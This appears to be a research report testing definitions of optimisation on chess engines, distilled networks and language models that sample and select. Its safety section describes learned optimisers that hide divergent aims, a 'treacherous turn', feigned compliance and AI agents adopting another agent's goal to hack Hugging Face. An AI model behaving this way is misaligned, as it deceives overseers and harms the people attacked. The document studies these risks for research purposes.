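# Testing formal definitions of optimisation on systems that mix search and heuristics

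## What it means to ask how much a system optimises

In AI safety research, to optimise is to push the world towards outcomes that rank high on some scale. This sense covers chess engines, thermostats, natural selection and people. The word has a narrower meaning in mathematics, where optimising a function means finding the input that gives it the highest or lowest value. Since 2008 researchers have proposed several formal definitions for determining whether, or how much, a system optimises in the wider sense. These definitions give conflicting results for systems that combine search with learned habits, as many capable AI systems do.

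Two ways of playing chess show the difficulty. A conventional engine compares thousands of continuations before each move. A newer kind of program passes the board through a neural network once and plays the move with the highest score. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of the newer kind that reached an Elo rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, reached 2858 and solved 99.6% of the same puzzles when it simulated 400 lines of play per move.

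The puzzle scores are close, but the ratings are further apart than they look. Under the standard Elo formula, a side rated 484 points lower would score about six points in every hundred games. This figure is rough because the two teams ran separate tournaments, linked by one shared rating. Labels such as "grandmaster" do not help much either. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that word for searchless networks, noting that one of them was rated 2895 against humans in fast online games and 2299 in a tournament of engines.

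Whether both programs optimise depends on the definition. If optimising requires comparing alternatives, the engine optimises and the network apparently does not. If winning is enough, both optimise, and the engine optimises more. One could also argue that the optimising happened earlier, when engineers trained the network on games from an engine that uses search, and that the finished network only contains the result.

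### Search, heuristics and distillation

Search means generating candidate actions or plans, evaluating them, and choosing based on the results. A heuristic is a built-in or learned rule that gives an answer or a preference without comparing candidates at the time. A hybrid system chooses partly by heuristics and partly by search, as all of today's strongest chess engines do. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives an example. A network's first output favours a move that wins a pawn. The program then tries out that move, finds a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate, and devotes more of its remaining search to a safer alternative. The initial preference is a heuristic, and the correction comes from search. But the search itself depends on heuristics throughout, because the network also steers it towards promising moves and estimates how good a position is wherever the search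 stops.

A policy is the rule that determines a system's actions from what it observes. Chess programmers often use the word more narrowly, for a network's list of move probabilities. In the wider sense, both the engine and the network have a policy, and two systems that work quite differently inside can have the same one. The objective is the quantity or ranking used to judge outcomes as better or worse. In chess, a win ranks above a draw, and a draw above a loss. The objective may be explicit in the program, or it may be found only in the procedure that trained the system or only in an observer's description.

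A world model is a system's account of how the world works. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) splits it into a description of which situations produce which observations and a description of how actions change the situation. A chess engine's world model is perfect because it is the rules of the game, but outside games a world model can be wrong.

Distillation is training a policy to reproduce directly the answers that a slower procedure, such as search, would give. Braun's system plays against itself, using 300 to 800 search steps per move. The network is then trained to predict the share of steps each move received, so the next version starts from preferences that the previous one needed a search to reach. On a larger scale, Ruoss and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to evaluate some 15 billion pairs of position and move, which would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days, and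 trained networks to predict the evaluations. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) makes the same distinction under other names. Direct optimisation works out an answer for the case at hand, while amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to solutions and applies it.

The line between systems that search and systems that don't is not clear. Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as playing without explicit search, yet their best version scores every legal move in turn, about thirty in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score. By the definition above, that is a search, though only one move deep. When Monroe and colleagues had their network score every legal move, its rating rose from 2374 to 2466. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that networks from the Leela project look ahead to future moves within a single pass through the network,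 although no one programmed them to search. To sort systems into these two groups, we have to decide how much comparison counts as search and how far inside a system to look for it.

### Selection and control

A game-playing engine tries many continuations and discards nearly all of them, but it cannot take back a move it makes in the game itself. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that these are two different things and that the word "optimiser" conflates them.

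A selection process can try many candidates and compare them, while a control process can carry out only one course of action. Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution, evaluates the new version, and continues from there. It gets direct feedback on each candidate, and a bad trial only wastes time, because the final output is all that matters. A heat-seeking missile is a control process. It flies a single path with partial feedback from its sensors, and every turn affects which later turns are possible.

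Optimisation is easier to measure in a selection process than in a controller. A selection process has an explicit set of possibilities and an explicit scoring rule, so an observer can compare its output with a random pick. A controller follows only one path, so the observer has to supply the alternatives, such as what an unoptimised missile would have done, and often has to guess the objective too. Demski calls measuring selection fairly objective and measuring control very subjective, and several of the formal definitions have difficulty with control for this reason.

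A planner inside a robot involves both selection and control. A delivery drone, for example, compares many routes on its map and then flies one of them. The planner's score as a selection process depends on how good its chosen route is according to the map, while the drone's score as a controller depends on where the parcels land. The two scores can differ completely. Levine describes a drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic even if its planner finds the best route on that map.

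Selection can also happen before a controller exists. Training a neural network is a search over possible settings of its weights, and it can produce a controller that does no search, such as the searchless chess network. Both chess programs are controllers during a game, but the engine also selects as it plays, while the network's selection happened during its training and in the searches that produced its training data.

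Demski tried to define the distinction between selection and control but did not succeed. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because the standard method for training neural networks uses noisy feedback and still looks like selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He thought the best criterion was whether only the end result matters or every step does, but this would class natural selection as control, and he regards it as an obvious case of selection. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object. That seems right for hybrid systems at least, since a game-playing program can usefully be analysed in both ways.

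### Why safety researchers want a definition

The worry is about systems that push effectively towards an objective nobody intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process that ranks actions by a criterion which leaves out some human interest can favour actions that damage that interest, without any hatred or conscious intention. Levine gives the everyday example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users, but whose makers measure success by time spent on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted scores well on that measure. A strong recommender would find such material reliably, while a weak one seldom would, so it matters how much a system optimises as well as whether it does.

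*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly states the argument's limits. Misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure can all cause harm by other routes. Training a system with a reward also does not show that the system maximises that reward once in use. The argument therefore applies to a particular system only if someone has established that the system is directed at something, and at what.

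Unintended objectives can also arise without anyone specifying them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a search over a rich enough space of programs may find programs that are themselves optimisers, with aims that differ from those of the original search and an incentive to hide the difference. By Levine's account, hundreds of AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 took on the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. In such cases, good behaviour is weak evidence that a system has the intended objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with a misaligned objective may appear compliant or helpful because appearing so is useful to it.

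How a system optimises may also matter. The research group Dovetail argues in *Agents are dangerous* that general-purpose search is especially hazardous because it applies to anything the system's world model covers. Demski thought that a trained controller without search could also be powerful and badly misaligned, but would be less likely to carry out an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. He added that nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident of this. If he is right, an engine that searches and its distilled copy could need different precautions even if they make the same moves.

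### Five families of definition

Dovetail works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. Its page *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, and a companion page, *Optimization*, adds that researchers also disagree on the intuitive idea. Alex Altair alone writes these pages to explain the group's agenda, so they are not a survey of the field. However, the variety of published definitions supports his claims, and most of these definitions belong to one of five families.

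- By internal search: a system optimises if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, as in the account of "mesa-optimisers" (learned systems that are themselves optimisers) that Demski was answering.
- By robust movement towards a target: Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls a whole system, surroundings included, an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points despite disturbances.
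- By improbability: a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares with several rivals, measures how unlikely an outcome at least as good would have been under some baseline without the optimising.
- By prediction: building on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, this family asks how much better a goal predicts the system's behaviour than chance does.
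- By adaptation: Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, ask whether a system would adopt a different policy if its actions had different consequences.

Suppose a distilled network chose the same move as its parent engine in every position. A measure based only on outcomes would give both the same score, but under a definition that requires internal search, only one of them could count as an optimiser.

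### What a good definition would do

Such disagreements are hard to settle by intuition, so it helps to ask the same four things of every definition.

One test of a definition of optimisation is whether its verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The detail may be part of the system's design or only part of its description, such as where an observer draws the system's boundary or how finely the observer divides up the outcomes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that, for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether they meaningfully have a goal depends on an arbitrarily chosen reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If these papers are right, no definition passes the test completely. Definitions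 could still differ in how much their verdicts change and in whether they make the arbitrary choice explicit. People can also dispute which details are irrelevant. For example, replacing a game-playing system's search with a distilled policy that makes the same moves in every familiar position makes no difference to the opponents it has met so far, but it may matter a good deal in a position unlike any in the training data.

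A definition should also allow for degrees. Demski lists a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program, and it is hard to say where in that series optimising begins. The same problem arises within Braun's chess program. Its rating on his scale was 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 search steps per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, with no clear threshold. However, a graded measure needs a unit that applies to all these systems, and chess ratings cannot be used for a thermostat.

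A definition of optimisation can also be hard to apply in practice. *Defining optimization* distinguishes having a definition from having an effective method for applying it, and suggests that approximations may be needed to bridge the two. Some definitions require access to a system's internals, while others require a full list of possible outcomes or a reliable way to determine what would have happened otherwise. Listing every outcome is easy in a toy problem but infeasible in chess. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, acknowledges that one often cannot apply the mathematics of the improbability measure directly.

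The last requirement is that the verdict predict something that matters for safety, such as what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions or how it will respond to obstacles. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair hopes for a classification that would separate more dangerous optimising systems from less dangerous ones. Any such classification has to add something to plain measures of capability, such as the time horizon Levine describes, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. On a set of software tasks, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it stood at about sixteen hours in May 2026. Researchers can track it without deciding what a goal is, and a measure of optimisation that only rose and fell with it would add little.

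## The systems used as tests, from fixed habits to full search

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, is a convenient example of a hybrid system because its heuristics and search are separate parts, so researchers can switch off the search and measure what remains. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method. Its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go but worked in almost the same way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero in detail.

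### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The program's heuristics come from a neural network. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also returns a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). It produces both in one pass, without trying any moves.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the network's probability for the move (P), the number of times the search has passed through it (N), and the average value of the positions found beyond it (Q). Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program then updates the averages for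 every move along the route. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

At each step down the tree, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N)

and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. U is large when the network likes a move that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to that move accumulate. Early choices therefore mostly follow the network's first guess, while later ones depend more on what the search has found.

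In an invented example, c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits across three moves, so the square root of the visit count is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The search examines B next, although A has the better average and the higher probability. If the new position beyond B has a value of 0.78 for the player choosing the move, B's average rises to (4 × 0.48 + 0.78) ÷ 5 = 0.54 and overtakes A's. If the value is −0.02, B's average falls to 0.38 and the search goes back to A. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

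The heuristics also limit what the search can find. The search may never visit a move with a probability close to zero, however good the move is. In training games, the designers mixed random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that the search might try any move.

The network learns from the search by distillation, as Braun's chess program does, with each move's share of the visits as the target. Training minimises the sum of three terms: (z − v)², where z is the game's final result and v is the network's estimate of it; −Σ π log p, which is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the visit shares π; and a small penalty on large weights. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as "its own teacher", began with random play and used no human games. Its longer training run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games.

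### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues also entered the network from the longer run in a tournament without search, playing its most probable move each turn. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Taken at face value, the full program's lead of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody could check that by direct play, and the estimate depends on a chain of opponents of intermediate strength.

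The network alone was still strong, coming within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to defeat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By this measure, a network that had learned from a good search played almost as well on its own as an older network did with search.

More search does not always mean better play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and the engine Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. Stockfish then evaluated positions with rules that people had written and tuned, but it has since adopted a neural network. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), however, one computer chess list in April 2026 rated Stockfish higher,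 at 3,652, than Leela Chess Zero, the open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, at 3,444.

Ruoss and colleagues measured the contribution of search in chess by comparing players that used three different amounts of it. Their tournament included networks that played their most probable move, networks that evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best move, and full programs that ran 400 search cycles per move.

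| System | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The two chess rows use the same rating scale, but the Go ratings use a different one. Looking one move ahead raised the two chess programs' ratings by 215 and 126 points, and tree search raised them by a further 478 and 440. Leela's network without any search came within 178 points of AlphaZero with tree search, so better heuristics can make up for most of the strength lost by not searching.

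### Strong chess without a search program

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues mainly asked how much of a searching chess engine's skill a network could learn. They used Stockfish to label their training data. It spent 50 milliseconds estimating the winning chances after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), was rated 2,895 against humans and 2,299 among engines. In the same engine tournament, Stockfish was rated 2,711 at the setting used to label the data, 412 points above the network's rating.

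Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle test appeared in the training data. The network therefore had to generalise rather than rely on memory, and it sometimes did so wrongly, which is one way that real distillation differs from copying.

The team also compared three prediction targets for a network: the value of each move, the value of each position, or the move that Stockfish chose. A network trained on Stockfish's choices can play from a single pass, while the other two must score every option and compare the scores. In a test with small networks, the single-pass network solved 65.7% of puzzles, the position-value network 77.5% and the move-value network 83.3%. These results don't show that comparing options caused the difference, because the move-value network also had roughly thirty times as many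 training examples. Further tests largely confirmed that the extra data explained its advantage.

The searchless player also used a search engine in some positions. When it was winning overwhelmingly, many moves scored close to 100%, and the network would switch between plans and sometimes fail to win. Whenever its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore consulted Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice. Whether this system counts as searching depends on whether that fallback is considered part of it.

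Later networks play better with less computation. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. Playing from single passes, their network outplayed the 2024 network by 75 rating points with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Replacing an older network in the full Leela engine with one of the same design added more than 100 points, so better heuristics improve play both with and without search. There is less evidence from games against people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, playing from single passes, won all five of its games against one person rated above 2100.

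Miłosz and colleagues point out that a network trained on a searching program's games makes different mistakes from that program when it plays without search, and so reaches different positions from those it was trained on. They gave one of these networks further training on games it played against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points, so solving puzzles and winning games are partly separate skills.

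In this work, "without search" means without a separate search program. Leela's networks may have learned to look ahead internally without anyone intending it, whereas *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model that its designers trained to do so.

### Language models that reason, sample and select

Language models can combine heuristics and search in more ways than a chess engine can, and the search may take place in the text they write. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built two versions of this from one model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had trained on written records of games. In the external version, an ordinary program runs the tree search and gets move values from the model. The model also generates the position that results from each move, so the search doesn't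 need a separate copy of the rules. In the internal version, the team trained the model on search trees written out as text, so that in a single call it writes its own tree of moves, replies and values, and then outputs a move.

The external version reached grandmaster level in chess while searching roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. The internal version played better with a larger search budget, as a conventional engine does. An observer looking only for a separate search program would find one in the external version but not in the internal one, even though the latter's text contains the candidate moves, their scores and the choice.

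General-purpose language models also give better answers when they do more computation per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides the methods for doing this into parallel, where a system produces several independent answers; sequential, where it improves one answer step by step; and internal, where the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use the internal method. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example.

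A single piece of such reasoning is hard to classify. The model may try one approach, reach a contradiction, and switch to another, which looks like search. It may also write a long derivation without trying any alternative, so we can't tell from the length of the text which of these happened.

Parallel sampling is easier to describe because the steps are separate. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a model that writes N pieces of reasoning about a question, each ending in a candidate answer. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Reward selection uses a separate scorer to rate each piece of reasoning and returns the answer whose reasoning scores highest. Reward selection is clearly a form of search, but voting is a borderline case because it counts the candidates without evaluating their quality.

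*KARL* (2026) notes that voting works only when answers can match, as names and numbers can. Two essays are almost never identical, so for open-ended tasks the paper suggests having a model read all the attempts and use them to write an answer, which need not be the same as any of them.

A system can also generate the correct answer without choosing it. If three of seven samples give 12, two give 15 and two give 20, a vote returns 12 even if 15 is correct. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes a persistent gap in accuracy between voting and a perfect selector, which would pick the correct answer whenever it appeared.

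*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 192 hard programming problems. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs for each problem, then compared them in pairs. A statistical procedure ranked the programs from these comparisons, allowing for the strength of each program's opponents. A single program was correct 61% of the time, and the top-ranked program 72% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 83%, so the model's own comparisons achieved half the possible gain.

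The system then discarded the lowest quarter of the programs, had the model revise the rest using its own criticisms, and repeated the process. After three rounds of revision, the chosen program was correct on 83% of problems. This matches the perfect selector's score only by coincidence, since revision can produce programs that were not among the first 20. On the hardest third of the problems, accuracy rose from 11% for a single program to 23% with selection and 50% with selection and revision. The whole process took about 285 calls to the model per problem.

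These gains depend on a good evaluator. In a separate check, the model identified the better program 86% of the time when it compared two programs, but only 59% when it scored each one alone. On a test covering many academic subjects, the method seemed to help where answers could be checked objectively and to do harm where they were matters of judgement. Formal mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because software can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero that works in the formal language Lean.

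Commercial products also combine these methods. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel. The user cannot tell from the single reply how many hypotheses the system considered or how it chose among them.

### The eight-outcome example

In all these systems, the heuristics are too complicated to write down and there are too many possible outcomes to list. A much smaller problem makes it possible to calculate exactly what each definition of optimisation returns. The example below is invented, and its figures are original calculations, not published results.

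A system makes three moves, each left (L) or right (R), and cannot undo them. Each of the eight possible paths leads to an outcome with a different whole-number value, from 1 (the worst) to 8 (the best). An arrangement specifies which path leads to which value. There are 40,320 possible arrangements, and two of them are the main test cases.

| Path | Arrangement one | Arrangement two |
|---|---|---|
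| LLL | 8 | 2 |
| LLR | 3 | 5 |
| LRL | 5 | 6 |
| LRR | 2 | 3 |
| RLL | 1 | 8 |
| RLR | 7 | 1 |
| RRL | 6 | 7 |
| RRR | 4 | 4 |

Five systems face this problem. Each of them receives the whole arrangement before its first move, though not all of them use it.

- The random chooser picks each of the eight paths with equal probability.
- The fixed path always goes LLL.
- Full search compares all eight outcomes and takes the path to the best one.
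- The hybrid always goes left first, then compares the four outcomes it can still reach and takes the path to the best of those.
- The stored copy looks up the arrangement in a table and follows the path listed there, which is always the path the hybrid would take. It compares nothing.

The next table shows what each system chooses and the result. The last column gives each system's average over all 40,320 arrangements, weighted equally.

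| System | Arrangement one | Arrangement two | Average over all arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | any path, 4.5 on average | any path, 4.5 on average | 4.5 |
| Fixed path | LLL, worth 8 | LLL, worth 2 | 4.5 |
| Full search | LLL, worth 8 | RLL, worth 8 | 8 |
| Hybrid | LLL, worth 8 | LRL, worth 6 | 7.2 |
| Stored copy | LLL, worth 8 | LRL, worth 6 | 7.2 |

In arrangement one, every system except the random chooser is certain to get 8, and the random chooser gets it one time in eight. The fixed path gets 8 only because the best outcome happens to lie where it always goes. In arrangement two, the same path leads to the second-worst outcome.

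The hybrid's first move follows a heuristic, which is to go left whatever the arrangement. This has the same effect as a network giving zero probability to every path that starts on the right, because the search never evaluates those paths. In half of all arrangements the 8 lies on the left, and the hybrid still reaches it. In the other half, the hybrid reaches the best outcome on the left, which is 7 in two-sevenths of all arrangements, 6 in one-seventh, and 5 or 4 in the few that remain. The hybrid evaluates four outcomes instead of eight, and its result is 0.8 lower on average.

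The example leaves out several features of the real systems. It has no opponent and no chance events, and the two searching systems read the exact value of each outcome, whereas AlphaZero relies on estimates that may be wrong. The stored copy also matches its teacher exactly, while the chess network stayed 412 points below its own. An exact copy is possible because the problem, unlike chess, is small enough for a table to cover. The table has 40,320 entries, each naming one of four paths, and fits into about ten kilobytes.

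Because the table covers every arrangement, the hybrid and the stored copy have the same policy, and testing them on more problems of this kind would not distinguish them. They differ in what happens between receiving the arrangement and making the first move. They also differ in their history, since someone had to work out the hybrid's answer to every arrangement to build the copy.

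## Definitions that look for search inside the system

The most direct way to decide whether a system optimises is to look inside it for an optimisation algorithm. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which researchers who study trained networks still refer to, defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because it runs no algorithm. The optimiser was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible ways to hold water.

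### Mesa-optimisers and tuned heuristics

Training a neural network is a search, so the training algorithm is an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimiser. If the trained network also runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimiser, a word they coined as the opposite of "meta-optimiser". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

The base objective is the score by which training selects networks, and the mesa-objective is the score by which the network selects its own outputs. Programmers choose only the base objective, so the two may differ. Hubinger and colleagues loosely compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success and produced humans, who plan for other ends and sometimes decide not to have children. Plants, by contrast, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

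In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most trained networks were more like plants, each one a collection of "highly-tuned heuristics". They used a simple model to show when training might produce search instead. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on making a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself in each situation, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

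(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. To take some invented figures, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five situations, a network that does no search receives 200 bits in each, while one that puts the entire budget into search receives only 100. With 50 situations, the network without search receives 20 bits in each and the searching network still receives 100. Tuned heuristics are therefore better below ten situations and search is better above ten.

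The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is false for chess, so it shows the direction of a pressure but not its strength. Hubinger and colleagues add that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy, since a short program that solves any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on computing time would instead favour working out the answers in advance. They also suggest that a network trained to play chess well, with no search program attached, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

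### Checking the five systems

To apply the definition, an inspector needs access to a system's internals and enough understanding to tell what the parts represent. The answer is yes or no, and for a yes the inspector must find candidates that the system generates, an evaluator that scores them by an objective, and a choice that depends on the scores.

These checks are easy to run on the five systems in the eight-outcome example because we know exactly how they work. The example and its verdicts are original to this report.

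| System | Candidates | Evaluator | Do the scores decide the choice? | Optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | none compared | none | no | no |
| Fixed path | none | none | no | no |
| Full search | all eight paths | value of each outcome | yes | yes |
| Hybrid | the four paths that start on the left | value of each outcome | yes | yes |
| Stored copy | none | none | no | no |

The hybrid and the stored copy take the same path in all 40,320 arrangements, yet only the hybrid counts as an optimiser under the definition. Hubinger and colleagues accept this kind of result and state that a model that stores the correct output for every input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser. The copy's builder had to evaluate four outcomes in each arrangement, or 161,280 in all. Under the definition, that work is attributed to the builder, just as the bottle cap is attributed to its designer.

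How well a system performs also doesn't affect whether it counts as an optimiser. The fixed path in arrangement one doesn't count as an optimiser even though it reaches the best outcome, while the hybrid in arrangement two does, despite reaching only the third-best outcome.

### Cases where the checks are unclear

A system that always goes left twice and then compares the last two outcomes passes every check. It averages 6 over all arrangements, compared with 4.5 for a system that compares nothing, 7.2 for the hybrid and 8 for full search. The results improve gradually as the number of candidates grows, but the verdict changes from no to yes between one candidate and two. Reporting the number of candidates instead would give a measure of degree, but not a very useful one, because AlphaZero's explicit tree search beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

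Chess networks make it hard to say what counts as an evaluator. Ruoss and colleagues' best player scores every legal move, and a program picks the highest. It passes the checks, even though its scores summarise searches that Stockfish had already done. A network that outputs only move probabilities also gives each legal move a number, and a program can pick the highest in the same way. If scoring options and picking the highest were enough, nearly every image classifier would be an optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues deny that classifiers generally are. The difference must lie in whether the numbers estimate how well each move would turn out or only reflect how strongly the network tends to choose it.

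A small change to the stored copy would make it pass. Suppose each entry in its table held four scores, one for each path on the left, and the system took the path with the highest score. It would still make exactly the same moves, based on the same past search.

Some methods find the best answer without trying any candidates. For example, a program can find the positive number x for which x³ − 15x is smallest by setting the formula for the slope, 3x² − 15, to zero and solving for x, which gives the square root of 5, or about 2.236. The program represents its objective explicitly and finds the exact optimum, but it isn't an optimiser under a strict reading of the definition because it never compares one value of x with another.

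Computers usually find square roots by refining a guess, which could count as a search at a lower level. Starting from 2, a standard method gives 2.25 and then 2.2361. But this search looks for a number whose square is 5, which is not the program's objective. The stored copy may also search, if it finds the right entry by going down the table and checking each one. It then generates candidates and evaluates them, but only for whether they match the arrangement. For the result to stay negative, the definition must also require that the search be over actions or plans and that these be scored on their results.

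The algebraic program would still fail the requirement to compare candidates. A broader definition could require only that a system work out its answer from an objective it represents. The algebraic program would then qualify, and the original stored copy still would not. The broader version seems closer to the definition's purpose, since changing the objective would change the program's answer whether or not it compared candidates.

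### Look-ahead in a chess network

With real networks, the inspector has to work out what the internal numbers mean. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried this on a network from Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search switched off. The network had learned to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier network. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it holds at a given square.

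The team chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so that simple heuristics were less likely to be enough to solve them. They focused on the third move of each solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about that third move should affect its choice of first move.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered version, with a piece moved or removed so that the best move changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured the effect on the correct first move. Copying the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, was equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log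 odds.

They also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier they trained to read the third move from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

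These results show that the network represents a future move and that the representation affects its choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares one line of play with another, which they would require before describing the process as search.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two good lines. Disrupting the square of the first move in one line made the network more likely to choose the other line, and disrupting the third move often had the same effect. This suggests that the network evaluates at least two candidate moves, including what happens later in each line. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. However, the components involved differed between positions that led to checkmate and positions that did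 not, and Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) also gives evidence that the network can work out a solution and then not play it. The study read off the move the network would play if its computation ended after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the unsolved puzzles. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

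To test whether a learned preference for safe play was responsible, the team altered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed, while it no longer solved 129 that it had previously got right. The preference did not come directly from the training objective. When the team ran the search that generates training targets on the lost puzzles, the search devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move.

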